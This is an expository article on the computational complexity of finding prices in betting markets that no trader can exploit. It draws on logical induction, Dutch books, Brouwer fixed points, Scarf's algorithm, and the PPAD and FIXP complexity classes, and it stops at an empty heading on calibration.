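# The computational cost of finding prices that no trader can exploit

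## What an unexploitable price is and why one always exists

In a market for bets on uncertain events, a list of prices is unexploitable for a given trader if the trader's response to it earns almost nothing, however the events turn out. Such prices always exist when the trader reacts continuously to prices. The short proof uses a theorem in topology that L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910, but the theorem gives no method for computing the prices. How long a computer needs to find them is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much time problems take to solve. The same question comes up in forecasting, in the design of prediction markets and in work on how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements.

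### Shares, worlds and traders

A share of an event A pays $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false. At a price of 0.70, a buyer risks 70 cents to gain 30. Anyone who would neither buy nor sell at that price is treating A as 70% likely, so a price between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability. The event can be anything with a definite answer, such as rain tomorrow or the 87,653rd digit of π being a 7. The π example and most of the definitions used here come from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

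A world is an assignment of true or false to every event with a price, so d events give 2^d worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues count every assignment as a world, even a contradictory one in which a sentence and its negation are both true. They do this because a reasoner with limited time can't always tell which assignments are contradictory. Including them all makes the market maker's task stricter, but it also simplifies the arithmetic.

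A trader is a rule that turns posted prices into an order, which is a number of shares for each event. Positive numbers mean buying, negative numbers mean selling, and fractions are allowed. A market maker, the algorithm that sets the prices, takes the other side of every trade. If the trader orders s shares at price p and each share pays w (either 1 or 0), the trader's profit on that event is s × (w − p). Its total profit is the sum over all events.

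In the world that suits the trader best, everything it bought comes true and everything it sold comes false, so it makes s × (1 − p) on each purchase and |s| × p on each sale. The trader's best-case profit is the sum of these amounts. Prices are unexploitable for that trader if this profit is at most some tiny tolerance.

This condition applies to a single round of trading. A trader *exploits* a market over many days if its profit grows without bound while its possible loss stays bounded. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day and a trader that buys one share every day. If a proof of the sentence arrives on day t, the trader has at most 50t cents at risk until then, and from then on it makes a certain 50 cents a day forever.

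### Dutch books

The practice of judging probabilities by betting against them goes back to the 1920s. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy worked out the theory independently, as Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*. Ramsey wrote his paper in 1926, and de Finetti had a complete account by April 1928. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money for one side whatever happens. Suppose a bookmaker prices rain at 0.60 and no rain at 0.50. A bettor who sells the bookmaker one share of each collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1 whether or not it rains. De Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, called degrees of belief coherent when nobody can make a Dutch book against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned Dutch books only in passing. This work led to the theorem that prices which break the axioms of probability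 always permit a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no Dutch book is possible against prices that obey the axioms.

Coherence only rules out a trader who gains in every world. An unexploitable price must meet a stricter condition, which is that the trader gains at most a tiny amount in whichever world occurs. No price can guarantee that limit against an unknown trader. For example, a price of 0.50 for a fair coin is coherent, but someone who buys a share of heads makes 50 cents if heads comes up. Any other price strictly between 0 and 1 has the same problem.

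The condition can be met because the market maker knows the trader's rule in advance. In the betting set-up that Gillies describes, a person must name a price without knowing whether the opponent will buy or sell, since someone who knew would raise or lower the price to their own advantage. The market maker, by contrast, knows how the trader would respond to any prices it might post. It can run the trader's rule on a candidate list of prices, see the resulting order, and post a different list if that order would be profitable for the trader.

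A trader can also implement a Dutch book. Let p be the price of rain and q the price of no rain, and suppose the trader orders 1 − p − q shares of each. At prices of 0.60 and 0.50, it sells a tenth of a share of both, collects 11 cents and pays out 10. In general, it makes (1 − p − q)² whether or not it rains. Its profit is zero only when p + q = 1, so preventing this one trader from profiting is enough to make the prices obey one law of probability. The market maker can still choose any prices on the line p + q = 1.

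De Finetti's standard requires a reasoner to know all of logic, because a bookmaker who knows one logical fact that the reasoner lacks can offer bets that guarantee the reasoner a loss, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) points out. Facing a fixed list of traders also avoids this difficulty, since the market maker has to withstand only those traders.

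### The existence proof

For a single event, school mathematics is enough to prove that an unexploitable price exists. Let s(p) be the trader's order at price p, positive when it buys and negative when it sells. If the trader doesn't buy at price 0, then 0 is unexploitable, because selling shares for nothing can't make money. If it doesn't sell at price 1, then 1 is unexploitable, because a share that costs a dollar never pays more than a dollar. Otherwise, s(0) is positive and s(1) is negative. Since s is continuous, it must be zero at some price in between, where the trader doesn't trade and so can't make money.

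Several events can't be handled one at a time like this, because the order for A may depend on the price of B. Garrabrant and colleagues treat all the prices together. Write p for the whole list, p_i for the price of event i and s_i(p) for the trader's order for it. They define a function, call it F, that nudges each price in the direction of the order and then clips the result so that it stays between 0 and 1:

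F(p)_i = max(0, min(1, p_i + s_i(p)))

If the trader wants to buy, the price goes up, and if it wants to sell, the price goes down. (Adding a number of shares to a price in dollars is an odd thing to do, as the paper admits. It does no harm, because the proof uses only the sign of each order.)

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that any continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point, meaning an input that the function returns unchanged. The set here is the cube of all price lists, with one dimension per event. F is continuous because the trader is, and the clipping keeps its output inside the cube. So there is a list of prices p* with F(p*) = p*.

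Look at any event i at those prices.

- If the trader wants to buy, F tries to raise the price. The price doesn't move, so it must already be 1.
- If the trader wants to sell, F tries to lower the price, and by the same reasoning it must already be 0.
- If the trader orders nothing, the event contributes nothing to its profit.

Neither buying at 1 nor selling at 0 can make a profit, so every term in the trader's total is zero or negative in every world. This makes p* unexploitable without any tolerance.

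Conversely, if p isn't a fixed point of F, the trader is buying something priced below 1 or selling something priced above 0, so its best-case profit is positive. The prices that leave the trader no gain in any world are therefore exactly the fixed points of F, and finding such prices is the same problem as finding fixed points of F.

This proof depends on continuity. Suppose a trader buys one share whenever the price is below 0.50 and sells one share otherwise. At 0.49 it buys, and makes 51 cents if the event is true. At 0.50 it sells, and makes 50 cents if the event is false. At any price, it gains at least 50 cents in some world. F sends every price below 0.50 to 1 and every other price to 0, so it has no fixed point.

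Garrabrant and colleagues connect this trader to a paradox about a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The sentence pays $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise, so the jumping trader, who buys in the first case and sells in the second, profits at every price.

Smoothing the jump fixes the problem. Suppose the order changes linearly from buying one share at 0.49 to selling one share at 0.51. It is then zero at 0.50, so the market maker can post that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity condition as meaning that the trader sees prices only to finite precision, so a small enough change in price barely changes what it does. That precision can be very fine. Near 0.50, a pricing error of x lets the smoothed trader make about 50x, so limiting its profit to a tenth of a cent requires a price accurate to about 0.00002. A steeper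 slope would require a more precise price.

### Two events and one trader

The prices of different events can depend on each other. For example, suppose events A and B have prices a and b, and the trader orders (1/2 − b) shares of A and (a − 1/2) shares of B. The trader's order for each event then depends on the other event's price.

Its profit is (1/2 − b)(w_A − a) + (a − 1/2)(w_B − b), where w_A and w_B are what the shares pay. When the brackets are multiplied out, the ab terms cancel, which leaves a simple expression for each world:

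| World | Trader's profit | Profit at a = 0.6, b = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A true, B true | (a − b)/2 | +0.05 |
| A true, B false | (1 − a − b)/2 | −0.05 |
| A false, B true | (a + b − 1)/2 | +0.05 |
| A false, B false | (b − a)/2 | −0.05 |

The profit when both events are true is the negative of the profit when both are false, so the trader gains in one of those two worlds unless a = b. Similarly, it gains in one of the two worlds where exactly one event is true unless a + b = 1. Both equations hold only at a = b = 1/2, and at those prices the trader orders nothing. So (1/2, 1/2) are the only prices at which the trader gains in no world.

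The trader's best-case profit is half of |a − 1/2| + |b − 1/2|, so if the market maker accepts a loss of one cent, the two prices can be off by a total of up to two cents.

We cannot set a first and then b, because correcting one price can make the other exploitable. Suppose b is slightly below 1/2. The trader then buys some A at every price, and the only way to deny it any profit on A is to set a = 1. At a = 1 it buys half a share of B, so b has to rise to 1 as well. The trader then sells A, so a has to drop to 0.

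Applying F repeatedly, the most natural way to look for the fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees, also fails. From (0.6, 0.5), which is close to the fixed point (1/2, 1/2), the prices move to (0.6, 0.6), then (0.5, 0.7), (0.3, 0.7), (0.1, 0.5) and (0.1, 0.1). Until clipping sets in, each step rotates the prices around the fixed point and multiplies their distance from it by √2. Once they reach the edge of the square, they circle it forever, repeating every eight steps. If the prices move by only a small fraction of the order at each step, they still spiral outward, but more slowly.

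### From a list of traders to one trader

So far we have considered a single trader, but a market maker may want protection against many, even an infinite list, such as every trading program of a certain kind. Garrabrant and colleagues reduce that case to the single-trader case by adding all the traders' trades together.

We can number the traders 1, 2, 3 and so on, multiply every order of trader k by a weight such as 2^−k, and have trader k start on day k. The combined order on day n is then a sum of n terms, which a computer can calculate. A finite sum of continuous rules is continuous, so the combined trader has an unexploitable price like any other. Trader k misses only its first k − 1 days of trading, and missing a finite number of days doesn't change whether its profits grow without bound.

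The market maker prices against the combined trader every day, with a tolerance of 2^−n on day n. The tolerances (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on) add up to no more than 1, so the combined trader never makes more than $1 in total, in any world.

Individual traders on the list may still be able to exploit prices that the combined trader can't. Suppose, ignoring the weights, that one trader buys a share of some true sentence every day and another sells a share of the same sentence every day. Their orders cancel, so the combined trader does nothing and can't exploit any price, but the buyer may still be making money from the seller. This can go on forever only if the seller loses without limit, which the full logical induction algorithm prevents by giving each trader a budget.

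Suppose each trader can lose at most $1. The weights add up to 1, so all the other traders together can reduce the combined profit by less than $1. The combined profit is at most $1, so trader k's weighted profit is below $2 and its actual profit is below 2^(k+1) dollars. This bound is about $2,000 for trader 10 and more than two quadrillion dollars for trader 50. A bound that large is little use in practice, but it is finite, and exploiting a market by definition requires infinite gains.

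### What the search costs

To turn the existence proof into an algorithm, Garrabrant and colleagues use brute force. They try every list of fractions between 0 and 1 in turn and stop at the first one that keeps the trader's profit within the tolerance. The search always ends. Best-case profit varies continuously with the prices and is zero or less at the fixed point, so it stays under the tolerance in some small region around that point, and every such region contains lists of fractions.

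Testing a candidate list of prices takes little computation, since it only requires running the trader once and adding up its best-case profit event by event. But there can be too many candidates to test them all. If each price is a whole number of cents, one event has 101 possible prices and two events have 10,201 possible pairs. Ten events have about 10^20 possible lists, which would take about 3,500 years to test at a billion per second. Twenty events have about 10^40.

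Such a search takes time *exponential in the number of prices*, because each additional price multiplies the work by a constant, here 101. In *polynomial time*, the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the size of the problem. A method that took d³ steps for d prices would need 1,000 steps for ten prices and 8,000 for twenty. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as the formal definition of "feasible", although a method with a large enough power is useless in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues also limit their traders to polynomial time, so on day n a trader may take a number of steps polynomial in n to work out its strategy.

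Adding prices therefore slows the brute-force search much more than adding traders does, because doubling the number of prices squares the number of candidates. Doubling the number of traders roughly doubles the work of testing each candidate, since the market maker has twice as many rules to simulate before it adds up the orders, but the number of candidates stays the same if the new traders bet on the same events as the old ones.

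None of this proves that finding the prices is hard. Brute force is a crude method, and for some traders the prices are easy to find. In the two-event example, they follow directly from a pair of equations. But a trader can be any continuous rule that a program can express, and the market maker may have no better way to learn about it than to try prices and see what it orders. Garrabrant and colleagues left the matter open, since they were after clear theorems rather than speed. They call the running time of their own algorithm "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the search lists the traders and the fractions. The open questions are how much time any method must take to find an unexploitable price, and whether that time has to grow exponentially with the number of prices that the market maker sets together.

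## From the existence theorem to a hardness class, 1954 to 2009

In 1954, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gerard Debreu proved that under mild conditions a market for ordinary goods has prices at which supply meets demand. In the simplest version of their model, each participant starts with a stock of goods, sells it all at the posted prices and spends the money on the bundle it likes best. Prices are in equilibrium if the participants together want no more of any good than there is, and any good left over has a price of zero. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation of Brouwer's. Chen, Paparas and Yannakakis point out in *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (2017) that the proof gives no algorithm for finding the prices.

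The link with fixed points runs in both directions. Let g_i(p) be the excess demand for good i at prices p, meaning the amount people want minus the amount there is. Only relative prices matter here, so we can scale them to add up to 1. Now define

F(p)_i = (p_i + max(0, g_i(p))) / (1 + Σ_k max(0, g_k(p)))

This function raises the price of every good in short supply and then rescales the prices so they add up to 1 again. Etessami and Yannakakis (2010), in *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria and Other Fixed Points*, use it to turn equilibrium prices into fixed points, much as the clipping function in the previous section did for unexploitable prices. They also go in the reverse direction, turning any continuous function f on price lists that add up to 1 into an excess demand function whose equilibria are fixed points of f. The excess demand at prices p is f(p) minus the multiple of p that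 makes the total value of excess demand zero. A general method for finding equilibrium prices would therefore also find Brouwer fixed points.

### Prices that never settle

*Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) describes markets in which the obvious way to find equilibrium prices fails. That method imitates a real market by raising the price of anything scarce and cutting the price of anything in surplus until nothing changes. In Scarf's markets, unless prices start at the equilibrium, they oscillate without tending towards it.

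One such market has three goods and three people. The first person owns one unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts. The second owns a unit of good 2 and wants equal amounts of 2 and 3, and the third owns a unit of good 3 and wants equal amounts of 3 and 1. If we hold the price of good 3 at 1, the other two excess demands are

g_1 = p_1(1 − p_2) / ((1 + p_1)(p_1 + p_2))

g_2 = p_2(p_1 − 1) / ((1 + p_2)(p_1 + p_2))

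Both excess demands are zero when all three prices are 1. p_1 rises when p_2 is below 1, and p_2 rises when p_1 is above 1. The two-event trader in the previous section produced the same pattern, in which each price's movement depends on the other price. If each price changes at a rate equal to its excess demand, then p_1² + p_2² − 2 ln p_1 − 2 ln p_2 stays constant. That quantity has its minimum only at the equilibrium, so prices that start elsewhere go round a closed loop forever.

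The loops also appear in the laboratory. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) describes an auction based on Scarf's model. Average prices orbited or converged as the model predicted, and the orbits ran in the predicted direction.

### Following a path to an approximate fixed point

Scarf then found a method that always finishes. He published it in November 1966 as a discussion paper, *The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping*, and in a journal the following year. The original version searches through combinatorial objects that Scarf called primitive sets. Later versions, including one by Harold Kuhn, are easier to picture because they divide the space of prices into small cells.

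With three goods, the price lists that add up to 1 form a triangle with one corner per good. The algorithm divides it into small triangles and labels each vertex with a good whose price F lowers there. Every vertex that isn't a fixed point has such a good, because F keeps the total at 1, so one price can rise only if another falls. F can't lower a price of zero, so no vertex is labeled with a good that is free there.

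Scarf's own orbiting market makes a good test. Take a grid with steps of 1/4, and label each vertex with the good whose price F lowers most. (At the three corners the demand formulas divide by zero, so corner i simply gets the label i.) With good 1 at the bottom left, good 2 at the top and good 3 at the bottom right, the labels are:

```
        2
       1 2
      1 2 2
     1 1 3 2
    1 3 3 3 3
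```

The second vertex in the fourth row, for example, stands for the prices (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). At these prices, people want 1/6 of a unit more of good 2 than exists, and no other good is in short supply. F moves the prices to about (0.43, 0.36, 0.21). The price of good 1 falls most, so the vertex gets the label 1.

A door is a side that joins a vertex labelled 1 to a vertex labelled 2. The outer edge of the large triangle has exactly one door, at the top of its left side. A walk enters there and continues from one small triangle to the next through doors. If the third vertex of a small triangle is labelled 1 or 2, the triangle has exactly one other door, and the walk leaves through it. If the third vertex is labelled 3, there is no other door and the walk stops. The walk can't return to a small triangle, since that triangle would need a third door, and it can't leave the large triangle, since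 the only outer door is the one it came in by. There are finitely many small triangles, so the walk must end in one with all three labels.

In this market the walk visits five of the 16 small triangles. It stops in the central triangle, whose corners are (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (1/4, 1/4, 1/2). The centre of that triangle is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the equilibrium that price adjustment circles but never reaches.

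A triangle with all three labels contains approximate fixed points. For each good, it has a corner where F doesn't raise that good's price. The triangle is small and F is continuous, so F can't raise that price by much anywhere in the triangle. The prices still add up to 1, so none can fall by much either. A finer grid makes these price changes as small as we like.

The same argument works for any number of prices. The small triangles become simplices, their higher-dimensional equivalents, and a door becomes a face that carries every label except the last. The outer boundary may have several doors, so Etessami and Yannakakis follow Kuhn in adding a layer of cells around it, with labels chosen to leave only one door on the outside.

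The walk evaluates F only at the vertices it passes, which can take much less work than testing the whole grid. But the path may cover a large part of the grid before it ends. Scarf supposed that the number of steps would typically be polynomial in the number of variables, and left the worst case open.

### How many price lists any method must try

Scarf's algorithm and brute force both treat the function as a black box. They choose a point, evaluate the function there, and use the answer to choose the next point. The query complexity of a problem is the number of evaluations that any such method needs in the worst case. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* (1989) that the query complexity of finding a fixed point is exponential in the number of variables. According to the abstract of the 1987 conference version, it is also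 exponential in the number of digits of accuracy.

*On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Fixed Points* states the bound compactly. Every deterministic algorithm needs (1/ε)^Θ(d) evaluations in the worst case to find a point in a d-dimensional cube that the function moves by at most ε. Here Θ(d) means d times some constant factor. This holds even when the function stretches distances by a factor barely above 1. (A function that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor is a contraction, and applying it repeatedly leads to the fixed point.) Yakov Babichenko later extended the bound to randomized algorithms.

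The usual way to build a hard function is to hide a long, winding corridor in the cube, with the only fixed point at its far end. Outside the corridor, the function moves every point in the same direction, so evaluating it there gives almost no information about where the corridor goes. An algorithm can therefore do little better than trace the corridor from the start.

For ten prices and ε = 0.01, (1/ε)^d is 10^20, about as many lists of prices as brute force would have to test on a grid with steps of 0.01. The theorem doesn't establish that 10^20 evaluations are necessary, because the constant in the exponent is unknown. If that constant were 1/2, ten prices would need only 10^10 evaluations, but twenty would need 10^20. With a smaller constant, the number of evaluations still grows exponentially with the number of prices, but it takes more prices to reach the same total.

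A market maker usually has more than black-box access, though. The traders that Garrabrant and colleagues consider are programs that the market maker can read. Any corridor has to be written into the program, so a clever enough algorithm might find its end by studying the code. The 1989 bound does not apply to such an algorithm.

### The class PPAD

When the function comes as a program, mathematicians have almost no techniques for proving that a problem takes a long time, so they compare problems with each other. Problem A *reduces* to problem B if any fast method for B would give a fast method for A. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and a hard problem is *complete* if it also belongs to the class.

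The best-known class of this kind is NP. Its search problems are those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, such as finding values for the variables that make a logical formula true. Some formulas have no solution, whereas every continuous function from a cube to itself has a fixed point. Search problems that always have a checkable solution form the class TFNP, and in 1991 Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou showed that they are unlikely to be NP-hard. Suppose we could turn every formula into a fixed-point problem and tell from any fixed point whether the formula has a solution. The fixed point for an unsatisfiable formula would then be a short, checkable proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most researchers doubt that such proofs exist for all unsatisfiable formulas, since that would make NP equal to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short, checkable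 proofs.

Papadimitriou then sorted these problems by the lemma that guarantees a solution. One existing class, for example, is based on the lemma that every finite directed graph without cycles has a node with no edge out. PPAD (short for "polynomial parity argument, directed") is based on a lemma about finite directed graphs in which each node has at most one edge in and at most one edge out. Such a graph consists of separate paths, cycles and isolated points, so a node with an edge out and no edge in starts a path, which must end at another node.

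When the graph is too large to write down, this becomes a search problem called End-of-a-Line. The nodes are all the n-bit strings. For any node, one short program computes the next node and another computes the previous one. Given a node with a successor and no predecessor, the task is to find any other node that has only one neighbour. We could follow the path from the given node, but with n = 100 there are about 10^30 nodes, and the path may pass through most of them. PPAD consists of the problems that reduce to End-of-a-Line. It contains every search problem solvable in polynomial time, and all of its problems belong to TFNP, so it lies between P and the search version of NP.

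Scarf's path fits this description almost exactly. The nodes are the cells with doors, and a short string specifies each cell by one of its corners and an ordering of the coordinates. A program finds a cell's neighbours by evaluating F at the cell's corners and looking for doors. The given node is the entrance cell, and every other end of a path is a cell with all the labels.

Scarf's algorithm keeps track of the door it entered by, but in PPAD the direction of travel must be determined by the current cell alone. Etessami and Yannakakis explain why we can't add the entry door to the cell's description. That would produce two copies of every cell, one for each direction of travel, and the outward-facing copy of the entrance cell would be a second end of a path that anyone could find at once. Instead, they compute the direction from the order of the labels and coordinates around the cell. In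 the flat example, the rule is to pass through every door with the 1 on your right, and all five steps of the walk follow it.

Finding approximate fixed points belongs to PPAD. Papadimitriou showed that a discretised version is PPAD-complete, so any End-of-a-Line graph can be turned into a function whose approximate fixed points identify the end of a line.

### Games and markets

A Nash equilibrium of a game is a choice of strategy for each player, possibly at random, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. John Nash used Brouwer's theorem to prove that one always exists. Between them, two teams (Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou; Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng) showed that finding an exact equilibrium for two players is PPAD-complete, as is finding an approximate one for any number of players. A fast algorithm for two-player games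 would therefore also find approximate Brouwer fixed points in any number of dimensions.

Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) added another problem to the class in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*. The problem is to compute approximate correlated equilibria, in which players may coordinate their choices, for games where each player's strategies form a polytope. Correlated equilibria are easy to compute in smaller games.

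For exchange markets, the difficulty depends on how readily people will substitute one good for another. Economists often describe this with a family of preferences called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". These have a parameter ρ that is 1 when goods are perfect substitutes and decreases as people become less willing to swap. Chen and colleagues completed the picture for approximate equilibria:

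| Preferences | Finding an approximate equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | Polynomial time |
| ρ between 0 and 1 | A convex program describes the equilibria |
| ρ from −1 up to 0 | A different convex program describes them |
| ρ below −1 | PPAD-complete |
| Goods wanted in fixed proportions (the limit as ρ → −∞) | PPAD-complete |

The people in Scarf's market want goods in fixed proportions, so they belong in the last row. His market is easy to solve because it has only three goods and a symmetric equilibrium, but large markets of the same kind can encode any problem in PPAD.

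A more general result in the same paper concerns markets where, at some prices, a good isn't in surplus and raising its price alone makes people want more of it. This can happen because the higher price makes the good's owners richer. If a type of preference allows such a market, then finding approximate equilibria is PPAD-hard for markets that mix people of this type with people who treat goods as perfect substitutes. By contrast, step-by-step price adjustment finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time in markets where raising one price never reduces demand for another good. Scarf's market doesn't meet that condition, since raising the price of good 2 reduces demand for good 1.

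### What PPAD-hardness is worth

Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems take more than polynomial time. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, every search problem whose solutions can be checked quickly would have a fast algorithm, including those in PPAD. A PPAD-hardness result therefore shows only that a problem has no fast algorithm unless every problem in PPAD has one.

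There are good reasons to think the condition holds. A fast algorithm for any one PPAD-complete problem would solve all the others, and economists, game theorists and computer scientists have looked for one since the 1960s without success. The black-box bound also rules out every method that relies only on evaluating the function, which includes all the general-purpose ones. Still, the evidence is weaker than for NP-complete problems, since PPAD could be easy even if NP is hard.

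It is also evidence only about the worst case. The hard instances are functions built to encode a long path, and ordinary traders may not produce functions like these.

### From fixed points to unexploitable prices

These results concern games and markets for goods, and applying them to bets takes a further derivation, which is not a theorem from any of the works above. It starts from an arbitrary continuous function f from the cube of price lists to itself. Consider a trader that orders f(p) − p at prices p, as if f(p) were the correct list of probabilities. It never orders more than one share of any event, and its rule takes hardly more work to compute than f does. In a world w, its profit is

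(f(p) − p) · (w − p) = Σ_i (f(p)_i − p_i)(w_i − p_i)

Suppose the market maker has found prices p at which this is at most e in every world. With p fixed, the profit is a linear function of w. If we replace w by a weighted average of worlds, we get the same weighted average of profits, which is also at most e. Worlds are the corners of the cube, and every point of the cube is a weighted average of corners. One of those points is f(p), so we can set w = f(p), which gives

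|f(p) − p|² ≤ e

At these prices, then, f moves p by a distance of at most √e, which makes p an approximate fixed point of f.

For example, let f(a, b) = (1 − b, a), which rotates the square of prices by 90 degrees about its centre. At (0.6, 0.5) it gives (0.5, 0.6), so the trader sells 0.1 shares of A and buys 0.1 shares of B. If A turns out false and B true, the trader makes $0.06 on A and $0.05 on B, or $0.11 in all. This is more than the squared distance between the two points, which is 0.02. To find a point that f moves by at most 0.01, we would ask the market maker for a tolerance of 0.01², or $0.0001.

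Any algorithm that can price against every trader of this kind can therefore find approximate fixed points, so the pricing problem is PPAD-hard even with a single trader. The 1989 bound also applies, so a market maker that can only post prices and watch the orders needs exponentially many trials in the worst case, and this doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Both results hold for small tolerances. Whether larger tolerances make the problem easier is a separate question.

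In the other direction, we use the clipping function F from the previous section, which adds the trader's order to the prices and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Its exact fixed points are unexploitable. Now suppose that p is nearly fixed, meaning that F moves no price by more than δ, and that the trader never orders more than M shares of any event, where M is at least 1. We consider an event that the trader buys.

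- If no clipping takes place, F moves the price by the full order, so the order is at most δ shares and can't gain more than δ dollars.
- If clipping does take place, F moves the price to 1, so the price was already at least 1 − δ. Each share can gain at most δ, and there are at most M of them.

The same reasoning applies to sales, so with d events the trader's best-case profit is at most dMδ. For ten events and orders of up to one share, a δ of 0.0001 limits the profit to a tenth of a cent.

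To conclude that pricing belongs to PPAD, we also need to know that finding the nearly fixed point belongs to PPAD. Etessami and Yannakakis prove this under two conditions. A computer must be able to evaluate the function in polynomial time, and the function must be smooth enough that knowing its input to polynomially many digits determines its output to the required accuracy. The second condition allows very steep traders. A slope of 2^n requires only n extra binary digits, and the smoothed trader in the previous section, with a slope of 100, requires about seven. But a program that squares a number n times in a row can produce a slope of 2^(2^n). With n = 50, the price would need about 10^15 binary digits, too many to write down in a reasonable time.

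For traders that meet these conditions, finding unexploitable prices is PPAD-complete. Adding more traders of the same kind doesn't change this. The combined order of a thousand such traders is at most a thousand times as steep as the steepest of them, so the price needs only about ten more binary digits. The exponential growth in the query bound comes from d, the number of prices that have to be set together.

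### Nearly fixed, or near a fixed point

A point that a function barely moves may be far from any fixed point. Suppose a trader orders (0.9 − p)/1,000,000 shares of an event at price p. The only exact fixed point is 0.9. But at a price of 0.1 the trader orders less than a millionth of a share and can't make even a ten-thousandth of a cent, so 0.1 is also unexploitable for almost any purpose. Etessami and Yannakakis call a point like 0.1 a weak approximation and a point close to 0.9 a strong one.

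Exact fixed points can also be irrational, which makes them impossible to write out in full as decimals. For example, if a trader orders 1/2 − p² shares at price p, the only price at which it orders zero shares is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. Two-player games with rational payoffs always have an equilibrium in rational numbers, but with three or more players every equilibrium may be irrational. An algorithm must then approximate the solution, and the kind of approximation matters a great deal.

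In two-player games, one can get a strong approximation by asking for a weak one with a much smaller error, which takes only polynomially many extra digits to specify. This method fails for games with more players. Etessami and Yannakakis build four-player games with a single equilibrium, in which the first three players' strategies encode a chain of squarings that starts from 1/2 and produces two tiny numbers, t and 2t. The fourth player earns slightly more by picking the strategy that corresponds to 2t. Picking the other strategy lowers the player's payoff by less than t, so the result is still a weak approximation with a tiny error. It is not a strong approximation, because the fourth player is choosing with certainty a strategy that has probability zero in the true equilibrium. Since t shrinks doubly exponentially with the length of the chain, writing down an error small enough to exclude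 this mistake would take exponentially many digits.

Finding strong approximations may not even be in NP. Etessami and Yannakakis show that a method for approximating true equilibria of three-player games could be used to decide whether √d_1 + ... + √d_n is at most k, for given whole numbers d_1, ..., d_n and k. This holds even if the method can be wrong about each probability by any fixed amount below 1/2. The sum can be extremely close to k, and nobody knows how many digits might be needed to tell them apart. Whether this decision problem is in NP has been open since the 1970s.

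They define a class for these harder problems, called FIXP, which covers finding exact fixed points of functions built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum and minimum. Computing Nash equilibria for three or more players is FIXP-complete, as is computing equilibrium prices in exchange markets whose demand functions use the same operations. If the functions may multiply only by constants and may not divide by variables, the class shrinks to PPAD.

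Showing that a problem has irrational solutions, or that approximating them is hard, doesn't prove that the problem is FIXP-hard. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cites the Hylland–Zeckhauser mechanism for allocating goods, where finding approximate prices is PPAD-complete but the FIXP-hardness of finding exact ones remains open. The companion class FIXP_a covers strong approximation, and *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) proves completeness for both FIXP and FIXP_a in several models of automated bidding in advertising auctions.

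A market maker needs only a weak approximation, because the bound of dMδ on the trader's profit depends on how far F moves the prices, not on how close they are to a true fixed point. PPAD is therefore the relevant class for unexploitable prices. FIXP would matter to someone who wanted the digits of the exact fixed point, for instance to treat it as the one correct probability.

The known limits on FIXP changed in 2026. In 2010, the best upper bound that Etessami and Yannakakis could give for approximating or comparing its solutions was PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, in any amount of time. That bound comes from treating fixed points as solutions of polynomial equations and inequalities. An *existential real sentence* states that such a system has a solution in real numbers, and the problem of deciding whether one is true was known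 to be in PSPACE. The counting hierarchy is a smaller class. It covers problems that a computer can solve by asking whether most candidates pass a test, where the test may itself involve questions of the same kind, up to a fixed depth. In June 2026, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed as an open question whether existential real sentences can be decided in the counting hierarchy.

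Two proofs place existential sentences about the real numbers in the counting hierarchy. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, presents one that ChatGPT wrote over a series of conversations ending on September 29. That proof places the sentences at the fourth level. OpenAI's own proof, dated October 4 and listed in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy", places them at the 26th. Both proofs also cover sentences that alternate between "there exists" and "for all" a fixed number of times.

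For FIXP, the prices can be found by repeated halving. The search first asks whether the function has a fixed point whose first price is at most 1/2, which is an existential sentence over the reals. It keeps a half that contains a fixed point, divides it again, and continues with the other prices in the same way. Finding d prices to k binary digits takes about dk questions, and a computation that puts these questions to the counting hierarchy stays within that hierarchy. The upper bound for strong approximation therefore drops from PSPACE to the counting hierarchy, which already contained the square-root problem.

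The proofs do not change what is known about the computational cost of finding unexploitable prices. They provide no fast algorithm, and weak approximation already had a much tighter upper bound because PPAD lies within the search version of NP.

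## Pricing one event at a time: calibration and defensive forecasting from 1998

A weather forecaster who announces a probability of rain each morning sets one price a day and learns the outcome by evening. The hardness results above need many prices that depend on each other, so they don't apply here. This problem is difficult because the forecaster may know nothing about how the outcomes arise, and an adversary may even be choosing them.

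### Calibration

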